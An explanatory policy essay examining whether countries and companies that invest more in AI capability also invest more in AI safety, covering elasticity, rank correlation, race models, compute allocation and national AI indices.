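# Does Investment in AI Capability Go With Investment in AI Safety? Evidence From Countries and Companies

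## What it means for safety investment to track capability investment

Capability investment is the money, computing power and staff that companies and governments devote to making AI systems more powerful, or to the capacity to build such systems. Safety investment is what they devote to preventing AI systems from causing harm, for instance through research into why models behave as they do or tests for dangerous abilities. A common claim in AI policy is that the countries and companies that lead in capability will also lead in safety.

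Governments and companies use this claim to justify large decisions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules that help determine whether it is safe. The paper uses this argument to support tighter export controls on chips. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* gives a similar reason for creating a state unit to back national AI champions, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justifies the company's existence partly by the need to do safety research on the most capable models.

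### Three possible findings

Companies and countries that invest more in AI capability may also invest more in AI safety. The two may instead trade off, so that those that invest more in one invest less in the other. Or they may be unrelated, in which case knowing what a company or country spends on capability doesn't help predict what it spends on safety.

The claim about capability leaders requires investment in capability and safety to move together. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) took the trade-off view, doubting that the race for AI supremacy can be reconciled with the push for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), partly supports the less familiar view that the two have no fixed relation. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power ("compute") among capability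 research, safety research and serving customers. The company can take extra compute for safety from the customers' portion, which raises safety investment and leaves capability research unchanged.

### Amounts, shares and elasticity

"Track" is an ambiguous word, and a good deal of the disagreement about AI safety spending comes from the ambiguity. A simple formula separates the meanings:

S = k·C^e

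In the formula S = k·C^e, S is safety investment, C is capability investment, and k is a constant that sets the general level of S. The exponent e is the elasticity, the percentage change in safety investment that goes with a one per cent change in capability investment. Given two observations, e = ln(S₂/S₁) / ln(C₂/C₁). Dividing the formula by C gives S/C = k·C^(e−1), so the ratio of safety to capability spending rises with C when e is above 1 and falls when e is below 1.

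Suppose capability spending rises from 100 to 400, and safety spending starts at 10, which is 10% of initial capability spending. The elasticity then determines the final level of safety spending.

| Elasticity | Safety spending when capability spending reaches 400 | Ratio of safety to capability spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (above 1) | 80 | rises to 20% |
| 1 | 40 | stays at 10% |
| 0.5 (between 0 and 1) | 20 | falls to 5% |
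| 0 | 10 | falls to 2.5% |
| −0.5 (negative) | 5 | falls to 1.25% |

In the middle row, safety spending doubles from 10 to 20 while capability spending quadruples, so the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. A company in this position can truthfully announce record safety spending, and a critic can truthfully reply that the ratio of safety to capability spending has halved. Whether the amount or the ratio matters more depends on the problem. The amount is the better guide if a given safety technique costs the same to develop however large models become, but the ratio is better if each new model brings new dangers in proportion to the money spent on it.

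Some proposals amount to demands for a particular elasticity. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies give safety a quarter of their compute by the time models score 205 on a general capability index, and progressively more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, according to the post. If capability compute keeps growing, a rising share for safety means an elasticity above 1.

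A negative elasticity e means that safety and capability investment moved in opposite directions, but its sign doesn't show which one rose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by moving compute to other uses. In its illustration, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute, while other research, which includes safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. With total compute unchanged, the elasticity is about −0.8, even though safety gains.

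Safety investment can also be insufficient at any value of e. For example, a company that always spent a thousandth as much on safety as on capability would have an elasticity of 1.

Safety shares can also mislead because the total they are a fraction of is often missing. In Larsen and Dean's starting figures, research outside capabilities is 4% of all compute but nearly 6% of research compute (4 parts in 68). Adding the 4% that runs safeguard classifiers, the automatic filters against misuse, brings the safety share of all compute to 8%. All three figures describe the same company on the same day. Real disclosures need the same care. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a share of research and development compute for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. That total excludes compute used to serve customers.

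Measured safety investment also depends on what is included in S. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research and acknowledges that the field often debates this. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, lean towards a broad definition of capability work. They want a definition that companies cannot game, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than leave out real capability work. The choice can change the elasticity of S as well as its level. Work that serves both purposes probably grows with the business, so counting it as safety will tend to make safety investment appear to keep up with capability investment.

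### Spending, practice and outcomes

Many arguments about who "leads in safety" are about responsible practice or safety outcomes, not spending. Responsible practice is what a government or company does to prevent harm, such as passing laws, testing models, publishing safety rules or admitting outside auditors. Safety outcomes are how safely AI systems behave in tests or in use.

Anthropic's comparison of American and Chinese developers uses one figure on safety practice and one on outcomes. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these developers and was arguing for restrictions on them,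 though the second figure comes from a government test. Neither figure measures safety investment, because a developer can get a model to refuse malicious requests while spending little, by copying known methods, or can spend heavily on research that has no effect on this year's models.

Promises are weaker evidence than any of these. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the Trump administration's strategy, calls for America to have the world's most powerful AI systems and for a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. Capability and safety move together in the plan, but the research programme counts as safety investment only when someone funds it.

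Even a country's score for safety practice depends on what the scorer counts. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". It rules out using its frontier-model provisions to create mandatory licensing, and sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A scorer who counts binding law would see a capability leader with weak safety practice, while one who counts government testing would see a leader building up its practice.

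How much safety investment improves outcomes is also uncertain, even in theory. In Gan's simulations, a policy of early safety research using compute diverted from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under one assumption about the underlying danger and from 25% to 14% under another. The model's inputs are assumed, but the results still show how much the benefit of safety compute depends on facts that nobody has measured.

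### Countries, companies and one actor over time

The claim that safety investment tracks capability investment can be about differences between countries, differences between companies, or changes within a single country or company as it grows, and the answers may differ. For example, a small company might raise capability spending from 100 to 200 in a year and cut safety spending from 20 to 15, while a larger one raises capability spending from 400 to 800 and cuts safety spending from 60 to 45. A comparison between the companies in either year would find that the one that spends more on capability also spends more on safety. But within each company, safety spending fell as capability spending rose.

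A company can stay ahead of its rivals on safety while loosening its own rules, particularly if the rivals are loosening theirs. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes Anthropic as long viewed as the most safety-focused of the major developers, and in the same passage reports that the company had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model.

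Findings about countries also cannot safely be applied to companies. A country's score combines its government, universities and firms, and a country with no frontier developer (a company that trains general-purpose AI at or near the highest level of capability) can still have strict AI laws. Statisticians call this kind of inference, from groups to their members, the ecological fallacy. A finding that high-capability countries regulate more would therefore be relevant to export controls or national champions, but would give almost no reason to trust the leading company in one of those countries. A snapshot of either countries or companies cannot settle whether further growth will bring safety with it, because that is a question about change over time.

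### Rank correlation

Money has units, so it allows an elasticity. Ratings and indices mostly do not: nobody can say that a country scoring 80 is twice as responsible as one scoring 40. For these the usual tool is rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. (Where items tie, analysts give them the average of the ranks they share and compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks.)

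If five companies, A to E, rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety practice, the differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. Spearman's ρ is then 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, which is strong agreement.

Companies that spend more on capability can also spend more on safety, yet spend less on safety relative to capability. If five companies spend 100, 400, 900, 1,600 and 2,500 on capability and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on safety, the two rankings are identical, so the rank correlation (ρ) is 1. But the ratio of safety to capability spending falls from 10% at the smallest company to 2% at the largest, and the rank correlation between capability spending and that ratio is −1. The elasticity of safety spending with respect to capability spending is 0.5 throughout.

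### Confounders and small samples

A confounder is a third factor that raises both measures and so makes them appear linked. Among countries, the obvious candidate is wealth, because rich countries can afford both data centres and regulators, whether or not either leads to the other. Researchers can account for this by comparing countries of similar wealth, or by calculating a partial correlation, which removes the part of the correlation that wealth explains. Its numerator is the correlation between capability and practice minus the product of each one's correlation with wealth. If capability and practice correlate at 0.6, and their correlations with wealth are 0.8 and 0.75, the numerator is 0.6 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0, so wealth accounts for the whole correlation.

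Controlling for wealth can remove a real effect if AI investment makes countries richer and richer countries then build better regulators. This kind of adjustment also can't show whether capability drives safety or the reverse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence* argues that trusted safety frameworks bring market power and leadership. If so, safety would be driving capability.

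Small samples are the harder problem to fix, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Five items can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 8 of those give a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least as high as the result above about one time in fifteen. The result is also sensitive to a single judgement. If an assessor moves company A from second to last on safety practice and leaves the others in the same order, ρ drops from 0.8 to −0.1. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided), a rank correlation must be about 0.65 in a sample of ten, 0.36 in a sample of thirty, and 0.2 in a sample of a hundred. A weak correlation among seven or eight companies is therefore poor evidence that capability and safety are unrelated, because a moderate link could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

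### Tests and predictions

The three hypotheses predict different results in each kind of data.

| Test | If they move together | If they are unrelated | If they trade off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries: rank correlation of AI capability with responsible practice | Positive, including among equally rich countries | Near zero among equally rich countries | Negative |
| Funding and compute: elasticity of safety investment | Above 0 (the ratio to capability investment holds or rises only at 1 or more) | About 0 | Below 0 |
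| Companies: rank correlation of capability with safety ratings | Positive | Near zero | Negative |
| One company over time: its practice as its models grow more capable | Rules and testing tighten | No pattern | Rules and testing loosen |
| Outcomes: model behaviour in safety tests | Bigger capability investors have safer models | No pattern | Bigger capability investors have less safe models |

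## Why the two might rise together, compete or be unrelated

Capability investment and safety investment can be correlated for several reasons, and the reason matters for policy. If companies fund both only because they are rich, a government that subsidizes chips for a poorer company may get more capability but no more safety. If safety researchers need to study powerful models, the same subsidy could increase both.

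### Routes to a positive link

Wealth is the simplest common cause, for both companies and countries. A company with plenty of money can hire talented people for both capability and safety work. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that if each further gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, a developer with more capability gives up less by spending on safety. The argument weakens if staying just ahead of a rival is worth a great deal at any level of capability.

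Safety research may also need strong models. A model that cannot carry out a complicated deception is of little use for studying how to catch one. This is part of Anthropic's case for building frontier models. Gan's equations allow for this effect, since the amount learned from a month of safety research can depend on how capable the current model is. The baseline holds that amount constant, however, so the headline results do not depend on this effect.

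Some safety work makes products more useful, so companies will fund it for commercial reasons. For example, customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files. Companies with more users also face more scrutiny from journalists, regulators and lawyers, and have more to lose from a scandal. That pressure would encourage responsible practices, such as publishing test results, at least as readily as research spending.

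### Routes to competition or to no link

A company has a fixed number of chips and researchers in any given month, so assigning more of them to safety leaves fewer for capability, unless they come from elsewhere in the business. Over several years the company can buy more chips and hire more people, so investment in safety and capability can both grow over a decade even if the two compete for resources within a quarter.

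Competition might lead a company to cut back on safety even when it has ample resources for it, because testing delays a release or a competitor has just caught up.

Founders' aims and national law could leave investment in safety unrelated to investment in capability. Some founders care more about safety than others, and those who care most will not necessarily raise the most money. A national law usually binds large and small developers alike, so it improves safety practice regardless of capability. A law that applies only above a certain scale, however, would create a positive link. Voluntary agreements can also apply equally to all their members. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits companies of very different capability to the same four layers of safety controls and audits.

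### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of rival pressure, a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system.

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
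4. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A successful winner gets 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − E, where E is its enmity towards the rival. At E = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at E = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Overtaking is then worth at most s − D to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − E). The runner-up holds back as long as s − D ≤ s(1 − E), which rearranges to s ≤ D/E. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

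s = D/E, or 1 if D/E is above 1.

A larger lead therefore lets the leading team choose more safety. For example, if team A has capability 0.9, team B has 0.6 and enmity is 0.5, A's lead is 0.3. A then chooses safety of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If A chose 0.8 instead, B could overtake it with safety just under 0.5. B would expect almost 0.5 from overtaking and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from letting A win, so B would overtake and A would lose the race.

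| Situation | A's lead | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| B catches up to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A pulls away to 1.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Both teams gain 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Enmity rises to 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

Only the gap between the teams matters here. When both gain the same amount of capability, safety stays where it was.

The model can produce opposite correlations between capability and safety in different data. At first, A's safety is 0.6 and B's is 0.3 if B matches A's score, so a snapshot of the two teams would show the more capable one taking more care. If A then improves from 0.9 to 1.0 while B jumps from 0.6 to 0.9, A's lead shrinks to 0.1 and its safety falls to 0.2. Someone who followed A over time would conclude that capability and safety trade off.

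Armstrong and colleagues also solve a version in which each team knows only its own capability. Each team chooses safety (s) in proportion to its capability (c), up to the maximum of 1. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the rule is s = c/1.5, which gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The positive link between capability and safety across teams therefore holds even when teams can't see each other's capability.

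When capabilities are public, more competitors make the race more dangerous because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the average lead falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Knowing capabilities can also add to the danger. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 50% if neither team knew even its own capability.

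This model treats a team's capability as given and its safety as a level of caution, so neither is something the team spends money on. It is therefore better evidence about how a leader behaves when its lead shrinks than about the elasticity of safety spending. It also assumes that each added point of safety reduces speed by a point, which rules out safety work that improves the product.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence that competitive pressure can lead to unsafe development. Participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their choices also depended on what their opponent had done before, and risk preferences alone did not explain them. Unlike the participants, companies face regulators, customers and lawsuits, so the effect on them is probably different in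 size, though plausibly in the same direction.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which rivals in a race deploy early, however large the shared loss from a catastrophe, because fear of coming second removes the value of waiting.

### Luck, cheap compute and better safety techniques

The highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. With p for a team's capability minus its safety, A's chance of winning becomes

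exp(m·p_A) / (exp(m·p_A) + exp(m·p_B)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If p is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, A wins 55% of the time when m = 1 and 98% of the time when m = 20. A very large m brings back the original model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety more reliably helps a competitor win. Luck also weakens the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities is harmful. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities reduces risk compared with each side knowing only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. A modest change in a model's assumptions can therefore reverse its result. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a summary of this work, cautions against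 relying heavily on any single model, including the one it describes.

The state that is behind in a race doesn't always take the greatest risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up.

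None of these models asks what happens when the inputs to AI get cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. The crucial number, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

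A developer could keep safety's share of its compute constant and still become more dangerous. If it multiplies safety and capability compute by the same factor, which is an elasticity of 1, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by that factor raised to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, compute quadruples, and the developer starts with a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 1.41 and the chance rises to 59%, but if θ is 1.5, the odds are multiplied by 0.71 and the chance falls to 41%.

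Jensen and colleagues expect θ to be low, or even negative, where the market rewards only safe products. Few people would buy a fast but unreliable self-driving car, for example. In such markets, customer demand gives companies a strong reason to invest in safety along with capability. That reason is much weaker for dangers that customers don't notice or don't bear, such as a model's usefulness to someone planning an attack on a third party.

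In the same model, helping a leader does not always help safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer pushes the probability of a safe outcome towards 1, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend on safety. But when θ isn't low, a small subsidy can reduce safety. Export controls or national champions might produce either a slight lead or a commanding one, and the difference matters for safety.

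Better safety techniques don't necessarily make AI safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this problem built by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. If a system with a performance of 100 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a new technique cuts this to 5%, the developer can keep the lower risk. Or it can beat its rivals by releasing a system with a performance of 120 that carries the old 10% risk. Economists call this risk compensation, and seat belts and bicycle helmets are familiar examples. It usually cancels part of the safety benefit, but competition between AI developers can make it cancel all of it.

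If developers have already pushed performance as far as they practically can, they can't trade the added safety from a new safety technique for more performance, so risk falls. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety breakthroughs may help most when companies care least about safety, because careless companies are the most likely to have reached that limit. A safety improvement can also raise total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that the modellers think are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

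Risk compensation complicates measuring the link between capability and safety, because safety investment and capability investment rise together, and may even cause each other, while safety outcomes stay flat. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be an example, if it made companies comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back.

### Why richer societies might choose more safety

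Growth theory gives a more hopeful prediction. In Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a society divides its workers and scientists between producing things to consume and producing safety. The yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is proportional to

consumption^ε / safety^β,

where both quantities are totals for the whole economy. If ε is larger than β, growth is dangerous when safety merely keeps pace. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.3, doubling both consumption and safety multiplies the risk by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%.

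Raising the safety share as it gets richer rescues this society. As people get richer, another meal or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy all the others is worth more. Aschenbrenner's example starts with a person who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000, or four times consumption. The value of a life-year relative to consumption is 6 × √g − 2, where g is current consumption divided by starting consumption. If consumption quadruples to $80,000, the ratio rises to 10 and a year of life is worth $800,000, ten times as much as before.

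A society with these preferences moves workers from producing consumption goods to working on safety, and the elasticity of safety spending ends up above 1. Risk rises at first because the economy is growing and almost everyone produces consumption goods (about 95% of workers at the point in the simulation that represents today). Risk falls later, when the shift towards safety outweighs the effect of growth.

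The result depends on several assumptions:

- A single representative decision-maker allocates resources for everyone, and does so optimally.
- The value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer.
- Risk depends on total consumption and total safety spending, so safety work can offset danger wherever it arises.
- ε is not too far above β. If it is, catastrophe becomes inevitable whatever society spends.

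The best policy can also be to let the safety share shrink. This happens when safety lowers risk more strongly than consumption raises it (β above ε) and the value of extra consumption falls more slowly, so that growth itself reduces risk.

The evidence for the model's inputs is thin. Aschenbrenner could not find good data on safety spending, but inferred from the recent appearance of fields such as nuclear security and AI safety research that such spending had probably risen as a share of output. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), calls safety "a luxury" and still relies on a planner who responds sensibly to risk. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a detailed critique written with input from Trammell, judged some objections to the 2019 paper strong and advised readers not to change their views much because of that paper.

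The growth model and the race models differ mainly in who decides. A planner who weighs everyone's consumption against everyone's survival has reason to spend more on safety as wealth grows. An AI company keeps most of the reward for arriving first but bears only part of the loss if something goes wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference for the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

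Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so the model doesn't show that companies race this fast. It adds an estimate of the size of the gap, and the finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to all, because rivals slow down only part of the way. Safety's share of compute is fixed in these runs, so competition does harm through speed, which would not show up in a company's safety budget.

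The growth model fits countries better, since a government can at least try to act for everyone, and the race models fit companies better. But governments race too, and the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues are about states. The theory still gives some reason to expect a stronger positive link among countries than among companies.

### Taking compute from customers

A company can take compute for safety research from serving customers instead of from capability research. In Gan's model of a single company, 50% of compute initially goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. If the company cuts the customer share to 35.2% and raises the safety share to 14.8%, it still reaches every capability milestone on the original date.

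Gan assumes that the value of customer services is proportional to the square root of the compute behind them, so customers lose 1 − √(35.2/45), or about 11.5%, of the value they would have received during the period. Nearly tripling safety compute speeds up safety learning by only about 36%, because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 58%.

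Putting a larger share of compute into safety early improves on that, because knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later stage and customers lose less while the company's total compute is still small. In the best schedule of this kind that Gan tested, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces that share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Customers give up the same total value, and the probability of catastrophe falls, as mentioned earlier, from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed danger at full speed.

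Taking extra safety compute from capability research is sometimes better than taking it from customers. It delays stronger models, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. A unit of compute taken from capability research reduces danger about 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research will release when it is finished. Taking compute from customers is better if their share of compute after that point is above 63.5%, and taking it from capability research is better if their share is below that.

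If all the released compute can serve customers, their share rises to 95%. Delaying capability research then does more harm, so the compute for safety should come from customers. If none of it can serve customers, because the chips suit little besides training, their share stays at 45% and some of the compute for safety should also come from capability research. The result also depends on the starting split. Once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, a small cut barely delays it, so it is the better source however much of the released compute customers can use. Gan reads one developer's 2026 accounts as showing a share above 64%.

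These figures are all results from a model, not estimates of real danger. The starting shares are assumptions. The 75% and the figure Gan used for how productive safety research is are both judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At a tenth of that productivity, slowing research no longer reduces danger more than taking compute from customers does.

The larger doubt is whether a company would choose any of this. In the model, a regulator imposes the split and the company has no aims. Gan also takes the growth of compute as given. A real company that cut its customers' compute by a fifth would probably lose revenue, and with it some of the money for next year's chips. Capability research would then lose out later. Researchers need several years of figures for all three uses of compute before they can say whether safety and capability competed.

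### Observations that would tell the routes apart

Wealth, model access and public exposure could each explain a positive correlation between investment in capability and investment in safety. The richest developers tend to have the strongest models and the most users, so a single ranking of companies cannot show which factor is responsible. Changes over time are more useful, especially when only one factor changes, such as when a rival catches up, a law takes effect, or outside researchers get access to a model they could not have built.

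| Route | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Shared wealth and talent | The link disappears among equally rich companies or countries |
| Safety research needs strong models | Safety research grows soon after a developer gets a stronger model, and outsiders' research grows when they get access |
| Safety work improves products | Most of the growth is in work that customers pay for, such as reliability |
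| Public exposure | Safety practice follows user numbers and scandals, even among companies with similar compute |
| Fixed compute and staff | The safety share falls when chips or researchers are scarce and recovers when supply improves |
| Customers supply the compute | The safety share rises, the customer share falls and the capability share holds steady |
| Pressure from rivals | A leader loosens its rules when a rival catches up and tightens them when its lead grows |
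| Risk compensation | A new safety technique leads to bolder releases, with no fall in harmful behaviour |
| Founders' aims | Differences between companies outlast large changes in their budgets, and shift when the leadership changes |
| National law | Practice jumps on the date a law takes effect, at strong and weak developers alike |

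## How countries are scored on AI capability and on responsible AI

Comparisons of countries usually rely on composite indices, which combine many indicators into a single score. Stanford University, the consultancy Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the news company Tortoise Media publish indices of AI capability or readiness, and three other projects score countries on responsible AI. Very few of the indicators measure spending, so comparing these indices can show whether countries with strong AI sectors also have good rules and institutions for AI, but not whether they spend more on safety.

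### How a composite index works

The makers of an index choose indicators, rescale them to a common range, weight and add them, and decide what to do about missing data. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, document each step for Stanford's index. They rescale every indicator with the formula

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

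In 2023 the United States attracted the most private AI investment, $67.22 billion, and China came second with $7.76 billion. If the lowest country attracted almost nothing, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China about 12, so the indicator mainly separates the United States from every other country. Rank correlation is useful here because it ignores the size of such gaps.

The weight given to each topic can change which country ranks higher. Suppose country X scores 80 on research and 20 on governance, while country Y scores 40 and 70. If research counts for 70% of the total and governance for 30%, X leads 62 to 49. If research counts for only 40%, Y leads 58 to 44. Stanford's default weights are the median choices of four senior members of its team, who also gave less weight to topics with poor data.

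Index makers also treat missing data differently. Stanford replaces a missing value with that year's median across all countries, so a country that publishes nothing on an indicator gets a middling score on it. Indices of responsible practice mostly give credit only for laws and institutions that researchers can find in public sources. A country that publishes little can therefore score in the middle of one index and near the bottom of another.

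### Indices of capability and readiness

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight groups, or pillars.

| Pillar | Weight | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Publications, citations, patents, notable models, software projects |
| Economy | 22.9% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Supercomputers, semiconductor exports, internet speed |
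| Policy and governance | 11.4% | A national AI strategy, AI laws passed, mentions of AI in legislatures |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Papers on responsible AI submitted to six conferences |
| Education | 5.7% | AI degree programmes taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Amount and tone of social media discussion |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Gender balance among people with AI skills |

Investment in companies makes up about 12% of the total score, and the number and power of supercomputers about 9%. So only about a fifth of the index measures investment in AI capability, as money or computing power, and most of the rest measures what that investment produces. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data on data centres, where much of the recent money has gone.

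The tool can rank countries by total or per person. The United States leads by total, but Luxembourg and Singapore lead per person. Totals are better suited to the claim about capability leaders, because it is about the countries that build the most powerful systems.

The 2025 edition of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, using 69 indicators for 195 countries. Its six pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The 2024 edition was narrower and measured only readiness to use AI in public services. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, it had 40 indicators in three pillars, weighted equally at each level.

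That change makes comparisons between editions unreliable. China rose from 23rd to 8th, but some of the rise may come from the new method. Iida and colleagues think China's position still understates its capabilities, because outsiders can see little of what its government does. China's rank also depends on which version of the index report is used. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported China in sixth place in December 2025, and Oxford Insights replaced the index report with a corrected edition in January 2026.

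The IMF's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and combines digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It mainly measures how well a society could adapt to AI, so a small rich country with good schools and courts can score highly without building any advanced models.

Tortoise's Global AI Index is closer to Stanford's. It ranks 83 countries on investment, innovation and implementation, using 122 indicators in areas such as talent, research, commercial activity and government strategy.

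### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The broadest measure of responsible practice is the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), which covers 135 countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) describes the index's second edition. Researchers in each country answered up to 382 questions about laws, policies and government activity between November 2023 and September 2025, and a second team checked the evidence.

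The index has five dimensions, each worth 20%. Within each dimension, AI policy counts for 60%, civil society for 10% and enabling conditions for 30%. The civil society part has one indicator per dimension, and the other two parts have these:

| Dimension | AI policy | Enabling conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and diversity | Gender equality; children's rights; cultural and linguistic diversity | Egalitarian democracy; device affordability; gender gap in mobile internet |
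| Ethics and sustainability | Fairness; transparency; human oversight; environmental impact | Rule of law; low-carbon energy |
| Labour and skills | Labour protections; reskilling; AI literacy | Skills and literacy; labour rights |
| Trust and safety | Safety and security; redress; impact assessments; AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | Cybersecurity; data protection; data sharing; consumer protection; peace |
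| AI use in public service | Public sector skills; disclosure of government algorithms; procurement | Civil society accountability; public service delivery; access to information |

For each policy indicator, a binding law earns more than a voluntary guideline, and wide coverage earns more than partial coverage. Countries also gain points for putting a policy into practice, for example through a regulator, a budget or an audit programme. After rescaling every indicator to run from 0 to 100, GIRAI combines them as follows:

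dimension score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions

final score = average of the five dimension scores × penalty multiplier

The multiplier lowers the score of a government that uses AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy, such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI weapons. The multiplier is 1 if the researchers documented no categories of such use, 0.96 for one category, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more.

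The United States scores 56.26, 45.78, 63.40, 59.21 and 62.11 on the five dimensions, an average of 57.35. Its multiplier is 0.93, which corresponds to two categories of use, so its final score is 57.35 × 0.93 = 53.34. Without this four-point penalty, and with every other country's score unchanged, the United States would rank 22nd instead of 27th.

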